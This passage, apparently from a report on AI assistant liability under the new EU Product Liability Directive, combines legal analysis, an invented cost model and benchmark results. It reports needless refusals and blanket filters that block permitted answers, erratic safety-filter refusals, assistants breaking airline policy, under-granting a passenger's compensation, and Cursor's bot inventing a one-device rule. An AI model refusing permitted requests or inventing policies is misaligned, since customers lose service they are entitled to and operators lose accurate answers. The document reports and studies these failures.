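The unpredictability of an assistant's answer does not help a company either. Courts take into account a product's ability to learn after its launch, and the preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Many assistants do not learn from their conversations, so a vendor could argue that the passage does not cover them. But it would be odd if a vendor were liable for unexpected behaviour that an assistant had learned and not for unexpected behaviour that was there from the start.

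Under the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the guest could not win just by showing that a rival's model follows safety instructions more reliably. The comparison could still be evidence of what people can reasonably expect.

The largest change for software is that manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after release. They can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if it comes from software they still control. They have control as long as they can supply updates. Suppose the model provider replaces its model in March, with the vendor's agreement, and the assistant starts approving cracked kettles. The vendor is liable for the March version even though the January version was safe. It is also liable if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. If a hacker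 exploits a security hole in the assistant, the hacker's role does not reduce what the vendor owes the victim.

The vendor might also rely on the *development risk defence*, under which a company is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not the company's own. Engineers have known for years that language models make things up and sometimes ignore instructions, so the defence will seldom apply to a refund assistant. Member states can exclude it for certain kinds of product.

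### How the claimant proves her case

The guest still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. If her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the assistant's instructions, the log of the conversation and the vendor's test results on damaged appliances. The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. The company can also request evidence from her.

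If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the claimant establishes the defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause such harm. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut both presumptions.

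The tribunal in *Moffatt* inferred carelessness from the wrong answer with little explanation. Under the Directive, a company that ignored a disclosure order would face a presumption with a clear basis in the statute. But the presumptions help a claimant less when the dispute is about what people did. If the vendor showed that the customer had used the cracked kettle for weeks and never read the assistant's reply, the guest's claim would probably fail.

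### Which losses count

The Directive compensates three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally

Compensation covers the financial consequences of this damage, such as lost income, and pain and suffering if national law allows it. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and family photos can claim for the laptop, but not for a file used for both work and private purposes. The EU excluded such files to avoid too many lawsuits. Lost data also has to cost the owner something, so the owner usually has no claim if a free backup exists.

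A false refund promise falls outside the Directive. The customer who was told "60 days" suffered pure economic loss, which is not on the Directive's list of compensable damage. The company's assistant was also not defective, because defectiveness depends on safety rather than fitness for use, and a wrong refund period does not endanger anyone. The customer keeps her claims in contract and for misleading statements, which the Directive leaves to national law.

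Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a business whose agent deletes its database, as happened to PocketOS, cannot. A self-employed photographer is a natural person, but she could not claim for lost client files because they are professional data. If the same agent wiped a student's holiday pictures and no copy survived, the student could claim.

The guest's scald is a personal injury, so it is on the list. Her claim is harder because, under the preamble, information is not a product and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. The Court of Justice had already drawn a similar line in 2021, when it held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

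The vendor would say that "your kettle is safe" is the same kind of advice. But a human columnist wrote the horseradish advice and the newspaper only printed it, whereas the assistant's software produced the answer about the kettle. The guest can say that the software malfunctioned, and the EU chose to treat AI systems as products because software can cause damage when it runs. This seems the better reading, though it is less convincing if the assistant copied a wrong sentence from the shop's manual, which is much closer to the newspaper case. No court has yet decided the question, which matters a great deal because customer-service assistants mostly give advice.

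The Directive would also help a European claimant in Garcia's position, because it covers software such as companion apps, requires courts to consider the needs of the intended users, and counts psychiatric illness as an injury.

### Who pays the guest, and who pays in the end

The guest can collect the full amount from any of the liable companies, because they are *jointly and severally* liable. The Directive overrides contrary contract terms, so the shop's terms of use cannot take away the customer's own claim if she is the one scalded. National law cannot cap compensation either.

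A court can reduce compensation because of fault, but only the fault of the injured person or of someone she is responsible for. It could award the customer less if she had seen water leaking from the crack and carried on using the kettle, but the same carelessness by a host would not reduce the guest's compensation.

Suppose a court awards the guest €60,000 and the shop pays. The shop can seek reimbursement from the vendor and the model provider, subject to the companies' contracts. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at €12,000, the shop may bear the other €48,000. If the guest had sued the vendor instead, the vendor might have borne most of the €60,000. Her choice of defendant can therefore change which company bears the loss, without reducing her compensation.

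The Directive barely addresses these internal disputes. Its advance waiver of reimbursement is open only to software makers with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover. National law determines whether a large model provider can get the same waiver, and some lawyers will argue that permitting it for small firms implies a ban for large ones.

The guest has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Her right normally ends ten years after the product's launch, or after its last substantial modification. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims from a special scheme, but they don't have to create one.

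### Germany is ready and Austria is not

Member states must have national laws implementing the Directive in force by 9 December 2026. These laws cannot be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except on a few points where it allows a choice, such as development risks.

Germany met the deadline with its first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989, introduced as the government bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). Parliament passed the bill on 8 October, and it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation. GDV, the German insurers' association, welcomed that the bill goes no further than the Directive requires, but predicted more and longer lawsuits because so many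 of the new legal terms are undefined. Insurers have an interest in predicting higher costs, but the dispute over information and software suggests that they are right about the undefined terms.

Austria's justice ministry did not send its draft to parliament until 23 October. According to Januschewsky, the government had still not introduced a bill on 4 December. Until Austria implements the Directive, a victim there cannot sue a company directly under it, because an EU directive does not create obligations between private parties. Austrian judges must interpret the existing 1988 Act in line with the Directive as far as the Act's wording allows. A victim who loses out because of the delay may be able to claim damages from the Austrian state.

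### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to fault-based claims that the product rules do not cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output.

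The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, citing "No foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Some members of the European Parliament had thought the law premature when the new product rules and the AI Act were not yet in force. Axel Voss, the member in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

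The withdrawal does little harm to the 60-day customer, because her assistant is not a high-risk system and she can show what it told her with a screenshot. It matters more to businesses and to strangers who lose only money, such as the rival shop whose orders an agent cancels. They could have used the proposed presumption, which was open to companies as well as individuals, though they would still have had to prove that somebody was careless.

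### Why the AI Act does not decide compensation

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide and deploy AI systems. Public authorities enforce these duties mainly with fines, which for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The money does not go to the people harmed, and the Act gives them no claim for damages. If the shop fails to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, an authority can fine it, but the customer who was told the wrong refund period gets none of the money.

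A breach of the Act can still help a claimant who sues under another law. Under the Directive, a court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine is not meant to prevent scalds, so a breach of it would not help the guest. The Act's requirements on testing, human oversight and record-keeping are more relevant, but they apply to high-risk systems, and a refund assistant would not normally be one.

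German law also requires anyone who culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others to compensate them, sometimes even for purely financial loss. It is unsettled which duties in the AI Act count as protective in this sense.

Under the Directive, compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A vendor that met every duty in the AI Act would therefore still owe the guest compensation if its assistant was unsafe.

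## What each liability rule rewards: a worked example

Under the new Directive, the vendor must compensate the scalded guest even if the vendor was careful. In an ordinary negligence case, it could defend itself with its test results. The liability rule also affects how companies set up their assistants before anyone is hurt. An operator can usually reduce violations by forbidding its assistant to discuss risky subjects or by paying for a better assistant, and its choice depends largely on which mistakes cost it money.

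### Who complains about a needless refusal?

After a violation, there is usually someone who can sue. Jake Moffatt, for example, had a screenshot of the wrong answer, two receipts and a loss that a tribunal could calculate to the cent.

A needless refusal rarely leads to a legal claim. Suppose a shopper asks an online retailer's assistant whether an oven fits a 60 cm gap. The retailer's policy allows an answer, but the assistant replies that it cannot discuss measurements, so she buys elsewhere. She has lost a few minutes and perhaps a better oven, and the retailer has lost a sale. She has no claim, because the retailer did not owe her an answer. The retailer may never learn why she left. Nobody sued Aesthetify over the true answers that its "Facharzt" filter suppressed.

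Some needless refusals do break a contract, for example when an assistant turns down a return that the terms allow. But the customer has to realise that the assistant was wrong, and many people will believe a refusal from a company's own service.

### Three ideas from economics

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard comparison of the two liability rules, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He judges each rule by the benefits people get from an activity minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. He leaves out legal costs and the question of who ought to bear a loss.

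His main example is driving. Under negligence, drivers take proper care because careful drivers owe nothing for accidents. But they still hit some pedestrians, and because they don't pay for those accidents, they drive too much. Under strict liability they pay for every accident, so they consider how much they drive as well as how carefully.

An operator also decides how much to use its assistant. Suppose a retailer with a well-tested assistant considers letting it advise customers on installing ovens. Each year, this would save $1,000 in staff time and lead to three wrong answers that cost customers $500 each. Under negligence, the retailer would not be liable because it had taken reasonable care, so it would save $1,000 while its customers lost $1,500. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $1,500, so it would leave installation questions to its staff.

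Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, was more concerned with whom to hold liable. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest putting the cost of accidents on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily pay or persuade that party to prevent the accidents. For a misquoted refund period, this reasoning favors holding the operator liable, because it can put a refund limit into its payment software. If only the model provider can fix the problem, the operator at least has a contract through which to ask. The argument is weaker for a small operator that had to accept the provider's standard terms.

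Customers are a poor choice to bear the loss, even though each of them could check the returns page. In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) describe a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If a careless victim can recover nothing, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution and rely on the victim to spend $50.

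Calabresi and Hirschoff also wanted to make the court's task easier. Under the usual American test for negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand, a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. They would have the court decide only who was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it, and hold that party strictly liable. The court then doesn't need to know what a better assistant would have cost.

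*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, opponents of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality. In the paper's model, the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

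Liability for violations resembles piece-rate pay. Courts can count misled customers and estimate their losses, but the operator owes nothing when its assistant fails to help the shopper who wanted to know about the 60 cm gap.

### Four ways to set up an assistant

Suppose the oven retailer is choosing how to run its assistant for the next year. A violation costs a customer $500. A needless refusal costs the customer $7 in lost time or a worse purchase and the retailer $3 in lost profit, for a total of $10. These figures and those in the table are invented.

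| Set-up | Violations | Needless refusals | Extra spending | Total cost to retailer and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Loose: the assistant answers everything | 200 | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| B. Medium: it declines doubtful questions | 50 | 1,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| C. Blanket filter: it declines whole subjects | 10 | 6,000 | $0 | $65,000 |
| D. Better assistant: stronger model, current policy data, more testing | 20 | 500 | $12,000 | $27,000 |

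The better assistant has the lowest total cost, although it causes twice as many violations as the filter. Switching to the filter would save $5,000 by preventing ten violations, plus the $12,000, but the 5,500 additional refusals would cost $55,000.

The retailer considers only its own costs, which depend on the liability rule. Under every rule, it bears the $3 cost of each refusal and any extra spending.

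| Rule | Loose | Medium | Blanket filter | Better assistant | Retailer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $3,000 | $18,000 | $13,500 | Loose |
| Strict liability, every victim claims | $100,000 | $28,000 | $23,000 | $23,500 | Blanket filter |
| Negligence, courts accept up to 20 violations | $100,000 | $28,000 | $18,000 | $13,500 | Better assistant |
| Strict liability, one victim in ten claims | $10,000 | $5,500 | $18,500 | $14,500 | Medium |
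| Strict liability, one victim in a hundred claims | $1,000 | $3,250 | $18,050 | $13,600 | Loose |

Without liability, the loose set-up costs the retailer nothing, so it has no reason to prevent violations. Shavell found strict liability efficient in a model where the company bears the full cost of its own precautions, but here the precaution is refusing to answer, and customers bear most of the cost. Under strict liability, the retailer compares $500 for a violation with $3 for a refusal, so it would turn away up to 166 customers to avoid one violation. Beyond 50, the refusals do more harm than the violation would have done.

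The filter comes out ahead by only $500, so a small change in the figures could reverse the result. Under strict liability, the retailer would pay up to $11,500 for the better assistant. The assistant is worth up to $20,000 to the retailer and its customers together, because at that price its total cost equals that of the medium set-up. At any price between $11,500 and $20,000, the retailer chooses the filter even though the better assistant would be best overall.

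Under negligence, the retailer owes nothing if it has no more than 20 violations. The filter also meets that standard but loses more sales, so the retailer buys the better assistant. However, 20 customers each lose $500 and get no compensation because the retailer was careful. Under strict liability, the retailer would have to compensate them. Calabresi and Hirschoff observe more generally that when injurers are liable only for carelessness, victims bear the cost of accidents not worth preventing.

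Strict liability could work if the law also charged the retailer the $7 that customers lose from each needless refusal. The retailer's costs would then equal the total costs in the first table, and it would choose the better assistant. But to charge for those refusals, a court would have to find thousands of people who left without complaining.

### When few victims claim

Many misled customers never claim, because they don't notice the error or don't think a small refund is worth months of emails. If only one in ten victims claims, a violation costs the retailer an average of $50 instead of $500. The better assistant is then no longer worth buying, and the retailer chooses the medium set-up. If one in a hundred claims, the retailer goes back to the loose set-up and pays $1,000 a year, while its customers lose $100,000.

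Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists the chance that an injurer will never be sued as one of the main factors in choosing between liability and safety regulation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to businesses that use AI. The smaller the share of the harm a business has to pay for, the less it spends on checking its AI's work, until it stops checking altogether. Checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that other businesses can use without paying, which further weakens the incentive to check.

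The incentive under negligence also depends on how many victims claim. If fewer than 42% do, the retailer would rather use the medium set-up and compensate those who claim than pay for the better assistant.

In this example, though, more claims do not always lead to a better outcome. If every victim claims under strict liability, the retailer uses the filter and the total cost is $65,000. If one in ten victims claims, the total is $35,000. If between 70% and 90% claim, the retailer chooses the better assistant. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts much the same, since a weaker penalty for violations leaves the retailer more reason to care about refusals. This does not justify discouraging claims, because when one in ten victims claims, 45 of the 50 get nothing. But awarding each claimant ten times the loss, an obvious remedy for under-claiming, would bring back the filter.

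### A provider protected by a cap

Suppose only the model provider can produce the better assistant, also for $12,000, and its contract with the retailer caps its liability at $2,000. The retailer is strictly liable to its customers and tries to recover what it pays them from the provider.

Customers' losses are $100,000 with the loose set-up, $5,000 with the filter and $10,000 with the improved model. Because of the cap, the provider would pay $2,000 in all three cases even if it accepted responsibility for every violation, so improving the model would not reduce what it pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it.

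The provider could still profit from the improvement by charging more for the model. The retailer would pay up to $11,500 extra, because it would save that much by giving up the filter. That is $500 less than the improvement costs, but the provider can sell the same improvement to other retailers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of market mathematically, with one provider and several competing firms. In the example, travel agencies' chatbots may give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms, not the provider, bear the cost of such accidents. A firm's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the model's errors are, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β determines how quickly more data reduces the errors. Each additional batch of data lowers the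 cost by less than the one before.

Both the provider and the firms can add data. The provider's data helps every firm but suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data. If the provider adds more, the firms add less, but the total does not fall. Each firm negotiates its fee with the provider separately, and the fee gives the provider only part of what the firm gains from a safer model. The provider may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry, even when the firms together would be willing to pay for more.

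Suppose the provider can charge each retailer half of its $11,500 saving, or $5,750. With two retailers, the improvement would save them $23,000 and cost the provider $12,000. But the provider would earn only $11,500 from it, so it would not go ahead. With three retailers, it would earn $17,250 and make the improvement. Large providers serve thousands of businesses, so improvements useful to nearly all of them are likely to be profitable. Providers are more likely to pass up worthwhile improvements that only a few operators need.

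Tsoy also finds that providers invest more when firms pay a subscription rather than by usage, and that the results are similar when the provider is liable for accidents. The second finding is a serious objection to the idea that the cap matters, because if fees adjust to reflect who pays for accidents, it matters less which company is liable. However, the result assumes that each firm negotiates its fee. A small retailer that accepts a standard price can choose a more expensive model, but it cannot pay its provider for each violation avoided.

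Economists disagree about what happens if the law sets a minimum level of safety instead. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer and a specialist that adapts its technology, and concludes that weak rules can backfire. Tsoy, whose model includes competing firms, finds no such effect. In that model, minimum standards increase spending on safety, although very strict ones may reduce profits so much that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market.

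Other proposals give the provider a reason to act without relying on its contract. A 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination claims over important decisions influenced by automated systems. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider agents that operate inside their users' accounts on websites. An agent's provider invests too little in safety if some of the harm falls on the website or third parties. Zhang and Xu would guarantee access only to agents that pass a certification test, so that a provider would lose business if it neglected safety.

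### An operator that cannot pay

The provider's cap does not affect the customers, who can still claim everything from the retailer, but they lose out if the retailer can't pay. Suppose it covers its running costs from sales but has so few assets that claimants could collect at most $10,000. Under strict liability, the loose set-up costs it $10,000, the medium one $13,000, the filter $23,000 and the better assistant $23,500. It chooses the loose set-up, owes its 200 victims $100,000, and pays them $50 each.

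Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*, meaning that it owns less than it might come to owe. Character Technologies is bankrupt, but a company can be judgment-proof before that point. In this example, the retailer avoids the loose set-up only if claimants could collect at least $23,000 from it. Under negligence, $13,500 is enough, because a retailer that buys the better assistant pays its price but owes no damages.

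A judgment-proof operator with a loosely controlled assistant also has lower costs than a careful competitor, so it can charge lower prices. Shavell lists inability to pay in full as another factor in choosing between liability and regulation. Regulators can set conditions before anyone is harmed, while the company still has money to spend on precautions.

Holding the other companies in the chain liable can also help, because it gives a solvent vendor a reason to be careful about whom it supplies. The EU Directive makes these companies liable to the scalded guest, but not to customers who have lost only money.

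### Reputation and competition

The calculation without liability leaves out the sales the retailer would lose when some of the 200 customers it misleads each year stop buying from it and warn their friends. If each violation cost the retailer more than $20 in future profits, it would give up the loose set-up even without the threat of a lawsuit. If each cost more than $350, it would buy the better assistant.

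Bad publicity can be expensive. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how users cancelled after Cursor's support bot invented a limit of one device per subscription. The chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. The invented policy was a violation, but it had the same effect as a needless refusal because it denied customers a service they were entitled to use.

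But Cursor's customers were programmers with the same problem at the same time, so they could compare notes. A customer who misses a refund deadline usually doesn't know how many others did. Shavell uses food poisoning to show why this matters. Restaurants that are not liable will take enough care only if diners know how risky each one is. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that charges more to cover better hygiene loses customers to cheaper places. Shoppers are in a similar position, since few can compare the error rates of two shops' assistants.

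Concern for its reputation can also make a company too cautious, since the press reports dangerous or absurd answers much more often than unhelpful ones. In the example, if each violation cost the retailer more than $450 in future profits, it would choose the filter, as it does under strict liability. When Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, suggested in 2021 that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a charger, Amazon quickly blocked similar answers. That was clearly right, because users lose almost nothing when Alexa refuses to suggest something so dangerous. But the publicity would have been much the same if the block had also stopped harmless answers about electricity.

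Competition for customers is a stronger objection, because a shopper who is refused an answer can buy from a rival. In a competitive market, the retailer's share of the cost of refusals may well be more than $3. At $3.10, a retailer under strict liability would already choose the better assistant over the filter. Strict liability may therefore work well for ordinary online shops and badly for businesses whose customers can't easily leave, such as the only airline on a route.

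Tsoy supports part of this objection. Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over the others. But competition also reduces profits, and in some versions of the model more competition leads to less safety spending overall.

### What a court would have to know

Negligence produces the best result in the example only because the court sets the standard of care at the right number of violations. Shavell assumes for simplicity that courts can easily judge whether someone took proper care.

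| Most violations the court accepts | Retailer chooses |
|---|---|
| 200 or more | Loose |
| 50 to 199 | Medium |
| 20 to 49 | Better assistant |
| 10 to 19 | Blanket filter |
| Fewer than 10 | Blanket filter |

In the last row, no set-up meets the standard, so the retailer is liable whatever it does. As Shavell notes, a standard that companies choose not to meet has the same effect as strict liability.

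Courts could easily miss the right range. The Hangzhou court compared a provider's reliability with the market average, so if every retailer used the medium set-up, a court using that test would accept 50 violations. The tribunal in *Moffatt* inferred carelessness from a wrong answer, and if courts did that routinely, no set-up would be careful enough. The Hamm judges, in their alternative reasoning about care, pointed out how easily the clinic had later fixed its chatbot, but they did not have to consider which true answers the fix had removed.

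A court that counted only the retailer's own costs would require the filter, even if it applied the Learned Hand test correctly. Compared with the better assistant, the filter costs the retailer $4,500 more and prevents $5,000 of harm. If the court also counts what the refusals cost customers, the extra cost rises to $43,000. An operator accused of not filtering enough should therefore use its chat logs to show the court how many legitimate questions a stricter filter would have blocked, because the claimant has no reason to raise the matter.

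Uncertainty about the legal standard can be enough to push the retailer towards the filter. Suppose it thinks a court is equally likely to accept 20 violations or only 10. The better assistant then costs $13,500 plus an expected $5,000 in damages, or $18,500 in total. The filter costs $18,000 and meets either standard.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2023) note in *The law and economics of AI liability* that the standard is hard to set for AI because producers have difficulty foreseeing errors and it is hard to define how closely users should monitor a system. Jurors may also decide whom they want to compensate and then choose the percentages of blame to match. In some US states, a victim who was mostly to blame gets nothing, while in others the victim's share of the blame only reduces the award. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries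 in the first group of states were less likely to put a victim's share above 50%.

### Cheaper and better assistants

The trade-off between violations and refusals can change. Tsoy assumes that more safety training does not make a model less useful, because the training can include ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones. Suppose the price of the better assistant in the example falls from $12,000 to $6,000. Under strict liability, the retailer's costs with that assistant fall to $17,500, below the filter's $23,000. Strict liability then leads the retailer to choose the best set-up and also compensates the 20 remaining victims, which negligence does not.

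A lower price for the better assistant does not solve under-claiming. If one victim in ten claims, the retailer buys the better assistant only if it costs less than $3,000. If one in a hundred claims, the retailer won't use it even for free, because it would still cost $1,600 in lost sales and damages, against $1,000 for the loose set-up. A better model would probably also make fewer mistakes in the loose set-up, where it answers everything, which would reduce the harm without any effort by the retailer.

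Operators are also likely to give better assistants more to do. An assistant that has answered refund questions reliably for a year may be allowed to pay the refunds itself, and then to negotiate with suppliers. Even if it makes fewer mistakes, each one may cost more than $500. Shavell's point about careful drivers who drive too much applies here. Under negligence, an operator that tests properly does not pay for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to ask whether the assistant should have the new task.

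## How firms and insurers have responded

The oven retailer's figures for violations and refusals were invented. Researchers have measured both for real models, mostly in simulated airlines, shops and banks. Companies' and insurers' reactions to actual mistakes provide a second, patchier source of evidence about the effects of liability.

### Violations in simulated customer service

Most tests of customer-service assistants follow the design of τ-bench, in which one language model plays a customer and the assistant gets a written policy and tools for looking up or changing records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the successor, τ²-bench, which simulates an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The assistant must refuse in some tasks and act in others. To pass, it must leave the records correct and meet the test's requirements for the conversation.

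*The Agent Knew* (2026) checks published runs of the airline tasks by four 2025 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Of the 894 changes the models made to the airline's records, 227 (about one in four) broke the policy. Many of the tasks involve requests the policy forbids, so the rate would probably be lower at a real airline, where most requests are routine.

An assistant can also break a rule while leaving correct records. Under US banking rules, for example, a bank that wants written confirmation of a customer's spoken complaint must tell her so and give her the address. If an assistant files her dispute without telling her this, the records will still be correct. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for such lapses on 120 tasks in six regulated sectors. The models reached the right result in 69% of the 840 runs, but reached it while following the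 required procedure in only 14%. In banking, the figures were 94% and 6%.

| Model | Right result (%) | Right result and right procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 2.5 |

None of these is a leading model of late 2026, and the percentages depend on another language model, which judged whether the assistant had followed rules about wording. On 120 runs that an expert also marked, the judge passed 33 and the expert 27, so the judge was slightly lenient. The results barely changed when Yu and colleagues used a newer judge, but both judges came from OpenAI. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a test of chatbots against organisations' own policies, warns that error rates vary with the judge's model family.

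The models that break the fewest rules are not always the most useful. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) compares 16 runs on tasks in customer-records software, including 165 tasks that prohibit something. Nemotron Super 3 120B respected the prohibitions in 95.2% of those 165 tasks, the best result, but ranked 14th overall. The paper cautions that this does not prove that safety reduces usefulness. An assistant that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule, which may explain the result.

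### Needless refusals and guesses

Researchers, like courts, pay more attention to violations than to needless refusals. One technical reason, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), is that nearly every task touches most of a policy, so tasks that break a particular rule are better at distinguishing one test from another. The customer-service checks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) flag an assistant that refunds more than the customer paid or opens an account based only on a name. The check on destructive actions flags only actions the assistant takes, so an assistant that refused every cancellation would pass it but fail any task that required a cancellation.

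*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) shows how erratic refusals can be. When asked to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the study excluded it from the analysis. In one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. Two slightly older Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, never refused. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason for them. The questions were nothing like a customer's, so the rates do not apply to a refund assistant. But an operator whose provider runs such a filter could lose customers because of refusals it did not choose and cannot explain.

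An AI assistant can also deny part of a claim while appearing to grant it. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a passenger of a fictional airline complains that her vegetarian meal was missing and that her flight landed more than four hours late. The policy entitles her to $50 for the meal and $150 for the delay. Working from the raw policy documents, Opus 5.5 treated the case as a flight disruption and left out the $50. It got both credits right when it had the same policy as an indexed wiki. Over the whole test, one wiki arrangement produced the right outcome on this complaint in 21 of 36 runs, and one raw-document arrangement did so in 7 of 36. These results cover only one complaint, and the wiki did not have an advantage at every stage. A passenger who receives $150 may never learn that the airline owed her $200, so she is unlikely to claim the rest.

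In September 2025, OpenAI published the clearest comparison of how often models guess, based on two of its models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often. OpenAI's researchers argued that this kind of scoring teaches models to guess. The models answered from memory, whereas a refund assistant is normally given the policy, so these rates don't predict error rates in customer service.

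No published test seems to measure violations, needless refusals and guessing together on current models. Existing results give little reason to assume that a model that does well on one will do well on the others. For example, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tie for the best results in CXBench but differ widely on procedure.

### A prohibition that improved the assistant

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that a software check reduced an assistant's rule violations and made the assistant more useful, whereas the worked example presented a filter and a better assistant as alternatives. The researchers put the check between the assistant and the booking records in τ²-bench's airline tasks. A language model wrote the check's 16 rules from the airline's policy document in a single step. The check blocked 33 actions, including 14 cancellations that the policy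 did not allow.

With the check, the rate of wrongful actions fell by 19 percentage points, and the share of tasks the assistant completed correctly rose by 15 points. The share it got right in both of two attempts rose from 26% to 44%. The test was small, and the true gain in completed tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 points. Ten attempts that had succeeded without the check failed with it, but the check had blocked nothing in six of them, so chance explains those six.

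The clinic's "Facharzt" filter checked words and could not tell whether a sentence was true. A cancellation has a fare class, a date and an amount, which software can compare with a rule. Such checks suit refunds and bookings much better than advice about a cracked kettle, where the advice itself does the harm.

### What three companies changed

Air Canada promised to update its chatbot after Jake Moffatt complained, before the tribunal ruled against the airline on 14 February 2024. Two days after the ruling, the airline's website no longer appeared to offer a chatbot, Belanger reports in *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*. Air Canada did not reply when Belanger asked whether it had withdrawn the chatbot.

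If the airline did withdraw the chatbot because of the case, the award of CA$812 can hardly have been the reason. In March 2023, the airline's chief information officer called the chatbot an "experiment" and said that the initial investment in AI for customer service was much higher than the cost of paying people to answer simple questions. An airline might drop such a project over hundreds of similar claims or a week of mocking headlines, but not over one small award. The ruling and the headlines came at the same time, so the timing cannot show which of them, if either, led to the withdrawal. In National Magazine, Barry Sookman wondered whether the airline would have done better to settle.

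Air Canada is still pursuing automation. *Air Canada targets more proactive, personalised passenger experience with AI* (Falconer, 2026) quotes one of the airline's vice-presidents on using AI to anticipate what passengers need and to give staff more time for them. *Air Canada adds $30 fee for phone bookings* (Morneau, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the airline began charging $30 per passenger for booking by phone, to encourage customers to use its "digital tools". If one of those tools needlessly refuses a customer's request, the obvious alternative of booking by phone now costs $30 per passenger.

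In April 2025, a software fault logged some Cursor users out when they switched devices. Cursor's support bot, which signed itself "Sam", invented a one-device limit and told one of these users in an email, quoted by eWeek, that it was a "core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread among programmers after a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit.

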